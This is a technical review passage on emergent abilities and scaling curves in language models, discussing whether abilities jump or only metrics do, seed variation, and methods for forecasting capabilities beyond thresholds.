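Arithmetic was one of the first skills that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. In the GPT-3 family, the smaller models got almost every sum with three-digit numbers wrong, while the larger ones got many right. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether the skill jumps or only the score does. If only the score jumps, forecasters may be able to predict the jump by measuring something in small models that improves more smoothly.

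### Wide gaps between models

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and they argue that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. One of their examples is a set of arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on these problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply. LaMDA, a family of Google models, needed about 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3 models could add and subtract three-digit numbers from 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, but needed 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for four- and five-digit numbers.

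These thresholds are much less exact than they look, because each family had few models and the biggest was often far larger than the rest.

| Family | Models | Compute of the largest (FLOP) | Multiple of the second largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 8 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 14 |
| LaMDA | 13 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 5 |
| Gopher | 4 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 43 |
| Chinchilla | 4 | 5.6 × 10²³ | 66 |
| PaLM | 3 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9 |

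Only the largest GPT-3 model could add four-digit numbers, so the threshold could be anywhere in a 14-fold range of compute. The rise within that range could be abrupt or gradual. There was also only one model of each size, so the curves can't show how much the results would vary between random seeds.

The threshold also differs between model families. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model trained with 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP beat chance, while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, despite being trained with more compute. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

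### The chance of getting every token right

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the way researchers score answers creates many of these jumps. A model writes its answer one token at a time. If the answer has L tokens and each is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^L.

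Now suppose that the average penalty per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, following a power law with constants c and a. Since the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability,

p = exp(−(c/N)^a)

accuracy ≈ p^L = exp(−L(c/N)^a)

For an answer of five tokens, this gives:

| Probability that each token is right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that a 100-question test records no right answers |
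|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 | under 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 | under 0.01% |

The number of wrong tokens falls linearly as p rises, but the accuracy barely moves at first and then climbs quickly. Raising p by one percentage point adds about 0.04 points to the accuracy when p is 0.3 and about 4 points when p is 0.95. The curve is steep but continuous, and longer answers make it steeper.

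Small test sets make the flat part of a performance curve look flatter. A model that gets 0.2% of answers right will usually get none right on a 100-question test, so it scores the same as a model with no ability. If the next model in the family is much larger, the published curve goes straight from zero to a high score.

The formula is an approximation because it assumes that token errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. In arithmetic, one missed carry can spoil several digits. Questions also differ in difficulty. If a model got every token right on half of the questions and every token wrong on the other half, the average p would be 0.5, but the accuracy would be 50% instead of the 3% the formula gives. Real curves can therefore be less steep than the formula implies.

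### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy rose sharply with model size when the answer had four or five digits. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. By this measure the models improved steadily. With a larger test set, even the smallest model was right more often than chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^L predicts.

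Four models are too few to establish either a smooth curve or a jump, especially since the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the second largest. The finding that the small models' scores weren't really zero is better evidence against a jump, because it doesn't depend on the shape of the curve between models.

They also looked at which scoring rules had produced the reported jumps. By an automatic measure, at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench showed possible emergence. More than 92% of the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent by hand appeared under two metrics. One was exact string match, which gives no credit for a partly correct answer. The other was multiple-choice grade, which gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. Both metrics are very common, so the 92% would be more informative if compared with the share of all BIG-Bench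 results that use them.

Finally, they created jumps on purpose. In small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs, the average error fell steadily as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images with an error below a strict cutoff, the ability to reconstruct photographs seemed to appear suddenly.

Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact match can hide gradual improvement, but they still found jumps in three tasks under metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the wording of two texts. Schaeffer and colleagues replied with simulations in which BLEU and one version of ROUGE also fall sharply when the error rate per token rises slightly. They conclude that some reported emergent abilities appear to be artefacts of measurement, but they don't claim that language models can't have such abilities.

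### When only the exact answer counts

A sum with four of its five digits right is still wrong, and a nearly correct program may not run. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that the measure that matters to policymakers may itself be discontinuous. A regulator who wants to know whether a model can write working malicious software learns little from a smoothly falling token error rate. The regulator needs to know when the success rate will become substantial, so a smoother metric is useful only if someone can convert it into a success rate.

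*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the pass-or-fail score but measures it much more finely. Its method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until one or two are correct, up to about 100,000 attempts, and estimates the success rate by dividing correct answers by attempts. A model that first succeeds on its 20,000th attempt therefore scores 0.005% instead of zero.

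If the formula above holds, plotting log(−log(success rate)) against log N gives a straight line with slope −a. The length of the answer only shifts the line up or down. Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. Their closest prediction, for a code-writing test, was 5.987%, and the actual score was 5.990%. Three other predictions were off by about 2%, 3% and 19% of the actual value. These are good results for scores that would often be zero on an ordinary test, but the target model was only 1.6 times as large as the largest model used in the fit.

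PassUntil did not make every task predictable. Hu and colleagues also tested it on eight tasks in which the model must pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five, the line bent downwards, so improvement accelerated as the models grew. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed even after 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to determine the line's shape.

The need to get several steps right can't explain this acceleration. If each step follows its own straight line, the hardest step eventually limits accuracy on the whole task, and the combined line bends the other way. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as the model grows. This fits the curves they observed, but they did not look for these mechanisms or use the idea to make a forecast.

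These results also show that judging a curve by eye is unreliable. Wei and colleagues had classed the pattern-learning tasks as improving smoothly and a task of naming films from emojis as emergent. With finer measurement, the emoji task followed the straight line, but most of the pattern-learning tasks did not.

### Multiple choice and the loss threshold

The p^L argument hardly applies to multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter. PassUntil doesn't help either, because guessing already scores 25% with four options. Researchers instead look for gradual improvement in the probability the model assigns to each option.

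LaMDA's jumps on several multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues measured performance with the Brier score. This score is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower is better.

But a Brier score can improve without the model learning any answers. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on one option at random scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% always scores 0.75, half as much, though it is also guessing. Wei and colleagues saw signs of this on three multiple-choice tasks. As LaMDA models grew, they assigned less extreme probabilities, and the average penalty fell for the wrong options as well as the right one. The penalties for right and wrong options diverged only at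 the scale where accuracy began to rise.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, raised a similar objection and looked for thresholds in pretraining loss instead of compute. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. They trained three of these models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested them every 43 billion tokens, which gave far more points per curve than the 2022 data had.

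Models of different sizes with the same loss had nearly the same scores. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then climbed. Those four were MMLU, the school-level maths problems of GSM8K, a Chinese translation of GSM8K, and a Chinese examination benchmark. On MMLU and the Chinese examination benchmark, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues scored the models by the probability of the correct option. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but it was no better than the 0.75 a model would get by giving every option equal probability.

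In a paper mainly about forecasting with fine-tuned models, Snell and colleagues also found that performance on MMLU and CommonsenseQA (a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge) shows a threshold when the score is based on log-probability. This is strong evidence that the choice of metric doesn't explain every threshold.

It isn't evidence of a discontinuity, though. Du and colleagues write the score, after subtracting chance, as

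score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is now the pretraining loss, η is the threshold, and f rises as the loss falls. In their data the scores climb gradually from the threshold, so this is a break in slope, not a step. The value of 2.2 isn't universal either. Loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens, so losses from models trained on different text are not directly comparable.

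### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

An average score can stay flat even when the scores that make it up change a lot. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) sorted the questions in six multiple-choice tasks by difficulty and tested 56 models on them. They scored the models with a variant of the Brier score that depends only on the probability of the right option relative to the others.

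As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then recovered, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. Below the threshold, the decline in one group roughly offset the gain in the other, so the average hardly changed. The average began to rise sharply at about the point where performance on easy questions started rising for the second time.

One of the hard MMLU questions asks which way heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, smaller models gave 18% probability to the right answer and 29% to the answer that would be right without the "doesn't". A model has to learn something about heat before it can make this mistake, so a somewhat better model can score worse. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a known pattern in which larger networks first do worse on new data and then better.

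The account is plausible, but the way they sorted the questions may exaggerate the pattern. They measured difficulty by the scores of the models below the threshold, so the hard group consists of questions on which those models did badly, and some of the later recovery could be a return to the average. Their continuous score also didn't remove the sharp rise in the overall curve on MMLU and arithmetic, although it did smooth the curve on a set of questions in Persian.

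If the account is right, a benchmark's average score can stay flat while the scores on its parts carry useful information. Wu and Lo use those scores to forecast accuracy beyond the threshold.

### Where the dispute stands

Researchers have not settled whether skills jump. The textbook chapter on scaling in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes emergent abilities as appearing suddenly but notes that others contest this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* finds that sharp transitions also occur in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations during a single training run. It leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in the mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* proposes a stricter standard of proof, under which a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds when the metric, question difficulty and prompt change,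 and if researchers can find a mechanism behind it.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating separate questions as one. The first is whether the curve is continuous. All the formulas these researchers have fitted to scores are continuous, and the 2022 data could not have shown a discontinuity because there was a 14-fold gap between models. The second is whether the curve is steep, which depends on the metric and the horizontal axis. Exact-match accuracy on long answers is steep in p, and an increase that looks gradual when plotted against loss could look different when plotted against compute.

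The important question for forecasting is whether the rise could have been predicted. The steepness of the curve doesn't settle this, since scores on the code-writing test rose steeply but predictably, while the accelerating tasks improved smoothly and were still hard to predict. Recent work has focused on this question, with encouraging results.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, look for a smooth quantity that is specific to the task. They feed a model an expert's worked solution and record how well it predicts each token, for example whether the expert's token is among its top five choices. They average the results, giving more weight to informative tokens such as rare ones. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still rank the right next step highly. When they combined such measures to rank 18 models on difficult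 reasoning tests, the correlation with the true ranking was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on general text. Within a training run, the measures roughly halved the error of forecasts extrapolated to 18 times the compute.

The most impressive forecasts so far come from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, who make the benchmark easier by degrees. They show a model part of a worked solution, hide a share of its words, or blend the model's choice of each token with that of a stronger model. In a family of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, GSM8K scores stay near zero until about 10²². With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%. They then fit one formula to all the scores:

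accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the logarithm of compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is the logistic curve. F, A, B and the three β's are constants to estimate. Accuracy stays at the floor F up to some point and then follows an S-shaped curve. Because help and compute add together inside σ, small models' scores with hints show how steeply accuracy should rise with compute. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

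This formula, fitted only to models trained with 10²⁰ FLOP or less, predicted the accuracy of a model with a thousand times as much compute to within 3 percentage points. The true accuracy was 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across GSM8K and two harder benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 points without.

With hints, small models can cross the boundary on an easier version of the task, which gives the forecaster data from both sides. However, the forecasts were retrospective, and van Adrichem and colleagues chose the formula after studying complete model families, including the large models. The method also requires worked solutions or a stronger model, which may not exist for a skill that no model yet has.

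### Which quantity a surrogate should model

If the scoring rule produces the jump, a surrogate should model the log-probability of the right answer and convert the prediction to accuracy at the end. Suppose the average penalty per answer token is 1.2 at 10²¹ FLOP and 0.6 at 10²², and keeps halving with each tenfold increase in compute. At 10²⁴ it will be 0.15, and accuracy on five-token answers will be exp(−5 × 0.15), or 47%. The accuracies at the first two scales are only 0.2% and 5%, and a straight line through them would predict 14%. The logarithm of the penalty does follow a straight line against log compute, so a GP fitted to it with a linear mean would get this case right. The GP's error bars can also be converted to accuracy. If the predicted penalty could be 20% too high or too low, the accuracy would be between 41% and 55%.

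This approach needs a penalty closely tied to the score. Hu and colleagues warn that a problem may have several correct solutions, so the probability a model assigns to one reference solution can understate its chance of success. On multiple-choice tests, as the Brier example shows, the penalty can fall simply because the model becomes less confident in its guesses.

If Du and colleagues are right about a task, the surrogate needs to model scores differently on either side of the loss threshold η. Scores from models that are still above η show only that it is lower than any loss reached so far. Even a good estimate of η may give a poor estimate of the compute needed to reach it. Under the scaling law from earlier, with an exponent of 0.05, a loss of 2.5 today and a minimum possible loss of 1.7, reaching a loss of 2.2 would take about 10,000 times as much compute as today. Reaching 2.1 would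 take about a million times as much, so an error of 0.1 in η would change the compute forecast by a factor of about 100. A larger exponent would make the forecast less sensitive to such errors.

A forecaster may also need both approaches together, because the smoother quantity can have a break too. Wei and colleagues measured the loss on three tasks in which LaMDA models had to write out an answer, including one on arithmetic with altered rules. The loss improved well before accuracy did, but it also began to fall faster at about the scale where accuracy began to rise sharply. Suppose that, in the example above, each tenfold increase in compute after 10²² FLOP cut the penalty to a quarter instead of a half. Accuracy at 10²⁴ FLOP would then be 83%, far above the forecast of 47%, even though the forecaster had modelled the right quantity.

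## Small models trained from many random seeds

Most scaling curves for language models show one training run at each size, so a sudden rise could come from the extra size or from luck. Two runs with the same size, data and settings still differ, because a random seed (the number that starts the computer's random number generator) determines the model's initial weights and the order of its training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured how much the seed matters by training small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, from hundreds of seeds at each size.

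### Counting and addition

In the counting task, the model is given two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and has to write out every number from one to the other. Zhao and colleagues trained 250 models of each size on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. For addition, they trained 200 models of each size on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They varied depth (the number of layers) separately from width (the number of attention heads in each layer). An attention head determines which earlier tokens the model draws on when it predicts the next one.

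A model can solve nearly every problem of the lengths it trained on and still fail on longer ones, so testing it on longer problems shows whether it learned a general procedure. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one with low accuracy and one with high.

On the counting task, the curve for seed 93 stays low and then jumps, while the curve for seed 205 rises steadily. These are the two most extreme of the 250 seeds. The same seed produces unrelated initial weights in models of different sizes, so each curve is effectively a series of independent draws. Seed 93's curve jumps when its draws switch from the low cluster to the high one. A steady rise like seed 205's occurs when every draw comes from the same cluster and that cluster's scores improve slowly with size.

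### How a rising probability produces a jump

Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and the chance of success rises over four model sizes.

| Size | Chance of success | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 45% | 43.3% | 5% |
| 3 | 55% | 51.8% | 90% |
| 4 | 70% | 64.5% | 90% |

The mean rises by about 9 to 13 points at each step. The most common score jumps by 85 points between sizes 2 and 3, although the chance of success rises by only 10 points there, its smallest increase in the table. The jump happens because success goes from slightly less likely than failure at size 2 to slightly more likely at size 3.

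Someone who trains only one model per size can't determine the mean or the most common score at each size. Across four sizes, there is a 39% chance that the results show a single clean jump, which could fall between any two neighbouring sizes. There is a 10% chance that they show no change and a 51% chance that they include at least one drop as the models grow.

Zhao and colleagues found much the same pattern in models trained on addition. The most common accuracy across runs jumped at a certain width or depth, while the mean accuracy and the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually.

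The chance of success can also fall as models become wider. In the counting task, mean accuracy dropped and then recovered with width, even though the runs that scored above 50% kept improving. The U-shaped curve came from the share of successful runs, which fell and then recovered, whereas Wu and Lo explained such curves by the difficulty of the questions.

Exact-match scoring can create artificial jumps, so Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any of its tokens. The addition runs still formed two clusters.

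### The smallest model that can learn the skill

The high cluster itself appeared suddenly. Highly successful runs first appeared at two heads per layer among six-layer addition models, and at three layers among models with eight heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity the skill requires. Most runs at these sizes still failed, and the most common result jumped only in larger models. In the counting task, one-layer models could not handle the longer sequences at any width, despite nearly perfect accuracy on the training lengths.

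Success therefore has two thresholds, the size at which it becomes possible and the size at which it becomes the usual outcome. A researcher with one run per size would probably miss the lower one. Even 200 failed runs can't establish that success is impossible, because with a success rate of 1.5%, all 200 would fail about 5% of the time.

A measured minimum size also depends on how people design and train the models. Papailiopoulos maintains a public contest to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Several entrants found that accuracy fell sharply below about 800 parameters. Others later trained a 62-parameter model that passed, and one entrant who set the weights by hand needed only 10 parameters.

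### From toy tasks to language models

Because training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, Zhao and colleagues started with pretrained models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then trained each whole model further on different mixes of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mix.

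With 5% MMLU data, most runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero on MMLU. With 10%, the runs split into one cluster near zero and another at 25% or above. With 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. Guessing scores 25%, so the models near zero were failing to give a valid answer. The clusters therefore mainly reflect whether a model had learned the answer format, a modest skill.

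The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers. Zhao and colleagues checked it with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the closest single-peaked one, and obtained a p-value below 0.001. The loss on the training text had only one peak, so the split was specific to MMLU rather than a general difference in quality between runs.

With the same 10% mix, the model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around 25% or higher. This suggests that larger models learn the format more reliably, but Zhao and colleagues gave the larger model five passes through the data and the smaller one only two, so the extra training may explain some of the difference.

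Partial reinitialisation shows that random differences in a small part of a real language model can determine whether it relearns a skill. It can't be used to estimate the odds for a full training run, because the 80 runs started with the same weights everywhere else and so leave out differences that arise earlier in training. A full run also uses far more text, and a model that failed in this short experiment might learn the format later.

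Zhao and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples were consistent with two rules, the correct one for English and a simpler one that moves the first auxiliary verb. On sentences where the two rules produce different questions, models with three layers scored around 70%. Most models with six layers scored 100%, and some scored 0%. Each larger model applied one rule consistently, and the seed determined which.

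*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about full training runs. It examines Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training, using ten complete runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to complete a repeated string of numbers. All ten runs learned it at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did.

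In each successful run, the probability of the right answer rose abruptly between two checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The rise came at different points for different seeds, but earlier on average in larger models. This helps explain why larger models succeed more often, since a model that tends to learn sooner is more likely to learn before training ends. Copying attention patterns from just after the rise into the last checkpoint before it reproduced most of the improvement, so learning where to attend seems to have been the bottleneck. However, the models were small, and each main test used a single prompt.

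*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied the same 50 runs and found that benchmark accuracy hardly depended on the seed. The only two outliers were runs with 410 million parameters whose training loss spiked. A benchmark averages over many questions, which hides much of the variation between seeds. If each of 1,000 questions depended on a separate coin toss, the score would vary between seeds by only about 1.6 percentage points. Individual answers did vary, and agreement between seeds was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The seed should therefore matter most for a narrow skill in models near the size where that skill first appears.

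### Sudden changes during training

Several studies from 2025 found abrupt changes within single training runs of small transformers. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained models with one or two layers on tasks such as adding neighbouring numbers in a list. The loss stayed nearly flat for a long stretch and then dropped sharply. The share of attention on the relevant inputs began to rise before the drop and changed more gradually. This earlier rise would be a useful early signal, but measuring it requires knowing which inputs are relevant, and so how to solve the task.

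The timing of an abrupt change can be predictable too. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, gave two-layer transformers a task that depends on finding one relevant token in a sequence. The length of the plateau closely followed

plateau length = 0.76 · d^1.29 · T^0.80 · B^(−0.80)

where d is the number of values that describe each token, T is the length of the sequence and B is the number of times the relevant token appears in it. Doubling the sequence length makes the plateau 74% longer. A researcher could therefore time the change on short sequences and predict when it will occur on longer ones.

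Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. After about 230 to 250 passes through the training text, the average length of its correct words began to rise quickly from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, while the loss fell smoothly. This is weaker evidence of an abrupt change inside the model, because Hong and Hong generated most of the text by always choosing the most likely next character. That choice can change suddenly even when the probabilities have barely moved.

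These experiments concern training time at a fixed model size, and a steep curve at one size doesn't establish a phase transition. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test from physics in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They trained models to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime p. They increased p to make the task larger, varied the share of all possible sums in the training set, and trained models from 50 random seeds for each combination. They measured how strongly the variation in a model's internal representations was concentrated in a few directions, rather than the model's accuracy.

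As p grew, the change in this measure became sharper and stayed at about 40% of the possible sums. The peak variation between seeds also kept growing instead of levelling off, which is evidence against a gradual change. Yet the seeds did not split into two clusters, even close to the boundary. So a sharp boundary doesn't imply the kind of split that Zhao and colleagues found, and a forecaster has to check for each separately.

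### Predicting a probability instead of a score

A single curve describes a skill badly when its scores fall into two clusters. In the example with scores of 5% and 90%, if both are equally likely, the mean is 47.5% and the standard deviation is 42.5 points. A GP that treated this spread as ordinary noise would predict 47.5%, a score that no run gets, with a two-standard-deviation interval from −37.5% to 132.5%. Classify-then-emulate suits this case better, with success and failure as the two regimes.

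The class probability means something different here, however. The heart-cell simulator always returned the same regime for the same input, so a probability of 50% reflected uncertainty that one more run could resolve. For a model trained from a random seed, 50% can be the true frequency of success, and more runs only make the estimate more precise.

One run per size can't reliably distinguish the two situations. Suppose four models of increasing size score 5%, 5%, 90% and 90%. A fixed boundary that was equally likely to lie in any of the three gaps or beyond either end would produce these scores 20% of the time. The rising probabilities in the table would produce them 15% of the time, so the result is almost no evidence either way. Repeated runs are much more informative. Five runs at size 2 would include both a success and a failure 93% of the time under the rising probabilities, and never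 under a fixed boundary.

Repeated runs can also give a forecaster examples of success before success becomes common. If 5% of small models learn a skill, a single run will probably miss it, but 50 runs have a 92% chance of including at least one success. The forecaster can then extrapolate the odds of success to larger models. In the table, a straight line through the log-odds at sizes 1 and 2 predicts a 61% chance of success at size 3 and 75% at size 4, reasonably close to the true values of 55% and 70%. Although most runs at sizes 1 and 2 fail, those sizes are enough to predict the jump in the most common score.

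This requires accurate estimates of the odds. The standard error of each estimate is about 3 percentage points with 200 runs per size, but about 15 points with ten runs, which is as large as the difference between sizes 1 and 2. Developers can afford many runs only for small models. A forecast for a single large run would still be a probability. Below the minimum capacity every run fails, so the data are again one-sided, with only failures, however many seeds the forecaster uses.

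## Extrapolating scaling curves from one side of a threshold

If every model so far has failed at a skill, forecasting success requires extrapolating beyond the data, no matter how many seeds the forecaster tried. Most forecasters fit a formula to the results of smaller models, while some train a neural network or a GP on other scaling curves. These surrogates are now fairly accurate for scores that have already begun to rise. They are little help when the threshold lies beyond the largest model, and the designers of one surrogate deliberately excluded most such cases.

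### Power laws and broken power laws

The simplest surrogate is a power law, y = a + b·x^(−c), where y is a loss or an error rate and x is compute, data or model size. On ordinary axes, it falls steeply at first and then ever more slowly. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* that many real curves don't have this shape. A power law can't stay flat and then drop, or rise for a while as error does in double descent.

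Their alternative multiplies the power law by an extra factor for each break:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means the product of the factors for all the breaks. The constant a is the value that y approaches with unlimited scale, b sets the curve's height, and c₀ sets its initial slope on logarithmic axes. Break i is at dᵢ, cᵢ is the change in slope there, and smaller values of fᵢ make the break sharper. The factor is about 1 well below dᵢ and about (x/dᵢ)^(−cᵢ) well above it, so the curve falls more steeply above dᵢ. A skill that starts at chance level has c₀ = 0.

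Sharpness determines whether a break gives any warning. Suppose an error rate starts flat at 1, with a = 0 and c₁ = 0.5.

| Compute, relative to the break | Error with a smooth break (f = 1) | Error with a sharp break (f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.966 |
| 10 | 0.302 | 0.316 |

With the smooth break, a model trained with a tenth of the compute already makes 5% fewer errors, which a large enough test could detect. With the sharp break, the reduction at the same compute is about five parts in a trillion. Beyond the break, the two curves are nearly the same.

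Caballero and colleagues compared their formula with four older ones on a public collection of scaling curves. Their formula gave the best extrapolation on 50 of 72 image tasks and 15 of 20 language tasks, and no other formula was best on more than 14% of either group. In most of these tests, however, the fitted points already included data from both sides of a break.

Caballero and colleagues also tried a harder case, training transformers to add four-digit numbers with training sets of different sizes and averaging over more than 1,000 seeds at each size. The curve broke sharply at about 415 training examples. They could extrapolate it accurately only when the fit included some training sets of at least 720 examples, 1.7 times the size at the break. They write that a forecaster would ideally need only points from before the break.

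Developers of large models have much less data than this. A curve with one break has six constants to estimate, but Google's PaLM family had only three models. If the break lies beyond the largest model, the fit can't detect it, and the forecast continues the last slope indefinitely.

Some researchers use the name "broken power law" for a different formula. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits loss with the sum of a constant and two power laws, a + b·C^(−c) + e·C^(−f). The steeper power law dominates at low compute and the shallower one at high compute, so if loss minus a is plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, the curve can only flatten as compute grows. The formula can therefore describe slowing progress but not a sudden acceleration.

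### A network trained on synthetic curves

Fitting a formula in the usual way gives a single curve with no error bars. In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer called NSL-PFN to forecast a probability distribution. During training, a program draws a random curve, hides everything beyond a cutoff, and trains the network to give high probability to the hidden points. After training on 1.6 million synthetic curves, the network can take the start of a real curve and return a probability for each of 1,000 ranges in which a later value could fall. The network learns about scaling only from the synthetic curves, so the choice of curves matters as much as the choice of kernel does for a GP.

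Lee and colleagues used three families of curves. The first falls without a break, the second falls with one to three breaks, and the third falls, rises and falls again. The tests used real curves. The numbers below are root mean square errors in the natural logarithm of the prediction, so 0.03 is an error of about 3%. The four-constant formula is an older formula whose curve can stay flat before it falls. The deep-kernel GP passes its input through a neural network before applying a kernel.

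| Data | Curves | NSL-PFN | Broken power law | Four-constant formula | Deep-kernel GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 72 | 0.028 | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.197 |
| Language tasks | 44 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.067 |
| Large language models | 192 | 0.027 | 0.100 | 0.041 | 0.101 |
| Double descent | 16 | 0.034 | 0.047 | 0.091 | 0.143 |

The deep-kernel GP had three to seven times the error of NSL-PFN, and in two of the collections some of its predictions were negative, which is impossible for a loss or an error rate. NSL-PFN's stated uncertainty was also the best calibrated on every collection except image classification. NSL-PFN did worse than simpler formulas on machine translation and language-modelling loss. Lee and colleagues suspect that those curves are so simple that training on complicated shapes made its predictions worse.

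The most important design decision for thresholds is where the program may place the cutoff. For a curve that falls with breaks, Lee and colleagues allow a cutoff only in the last segment, after every break. They argue that unexpected future breaks are too difficult to predict because almost anything could happen, and that training on them would produce excessive uncertainty and worse forecasts. They do allow a cutoff while a curve is rising, because experience suggests that a rising error eventually falls again.

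This is a reasonable choice for planning ordinary training runs, but the error bars then hold only if the curve doesn't break again. Suppose the 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time when no break occurs and never when one does. If one curve in five breaks within the forecast range, the intervals will contain the true value only 72% of the time. The network's forecast missed such a break in one of the double-descent tests, where the data ended before the error began to rise. Lee and colleagues regard that case as inherently difficult.

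A flat curve is a partial exception. As Lee and colleagues note, a flat stretch could mean that progress has finished or that it hasn't started. The family without breaks includes curves that begin flat and then fall, and the cutoff can come anywhere on them, so the network has trained on examples where the drop comes after the cutoff. It can therefore give some probability to both outcomes, but how much depends on how often each occurred among the synthetic curves, which is not evidence about any particular skill.

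### Learning the kernel from past training runs

A forecaster can also learn what to expect from real curves. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (Lin, Ament and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual kernel formula with statistics from past data. If yᵢ(t) is the value of past curve i at point t, then

m(t) = average of yᵢ(t)

k(t, t′) = average of (yᵢ(t) − m(t)) · (yᵢ(t′) − m(t′))

Here the averages are over all the past curves. The method beat a transformer at extrapolating learning curves.

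An empirical GP can anticipate a jump if earlier curves contained one. Suppose 20 earlier skills all scored 2% up to 10²³ FLOP, and six of them then jumped to 60% by 10²⁴. The prior mean at 10²⁴ is 19.4%, with a standard deviation of 26.6 percentage points. A new skill that has scored 2% so far gets the same forecast, because the earlier skills' flat scores did not vary and therefore have zero covariance with their later scores. An ordinary GP fitted to the same flat scores predicted 2% with no uncertainty. The empirical GP improves on this because its prior includes the six jumps already observed.

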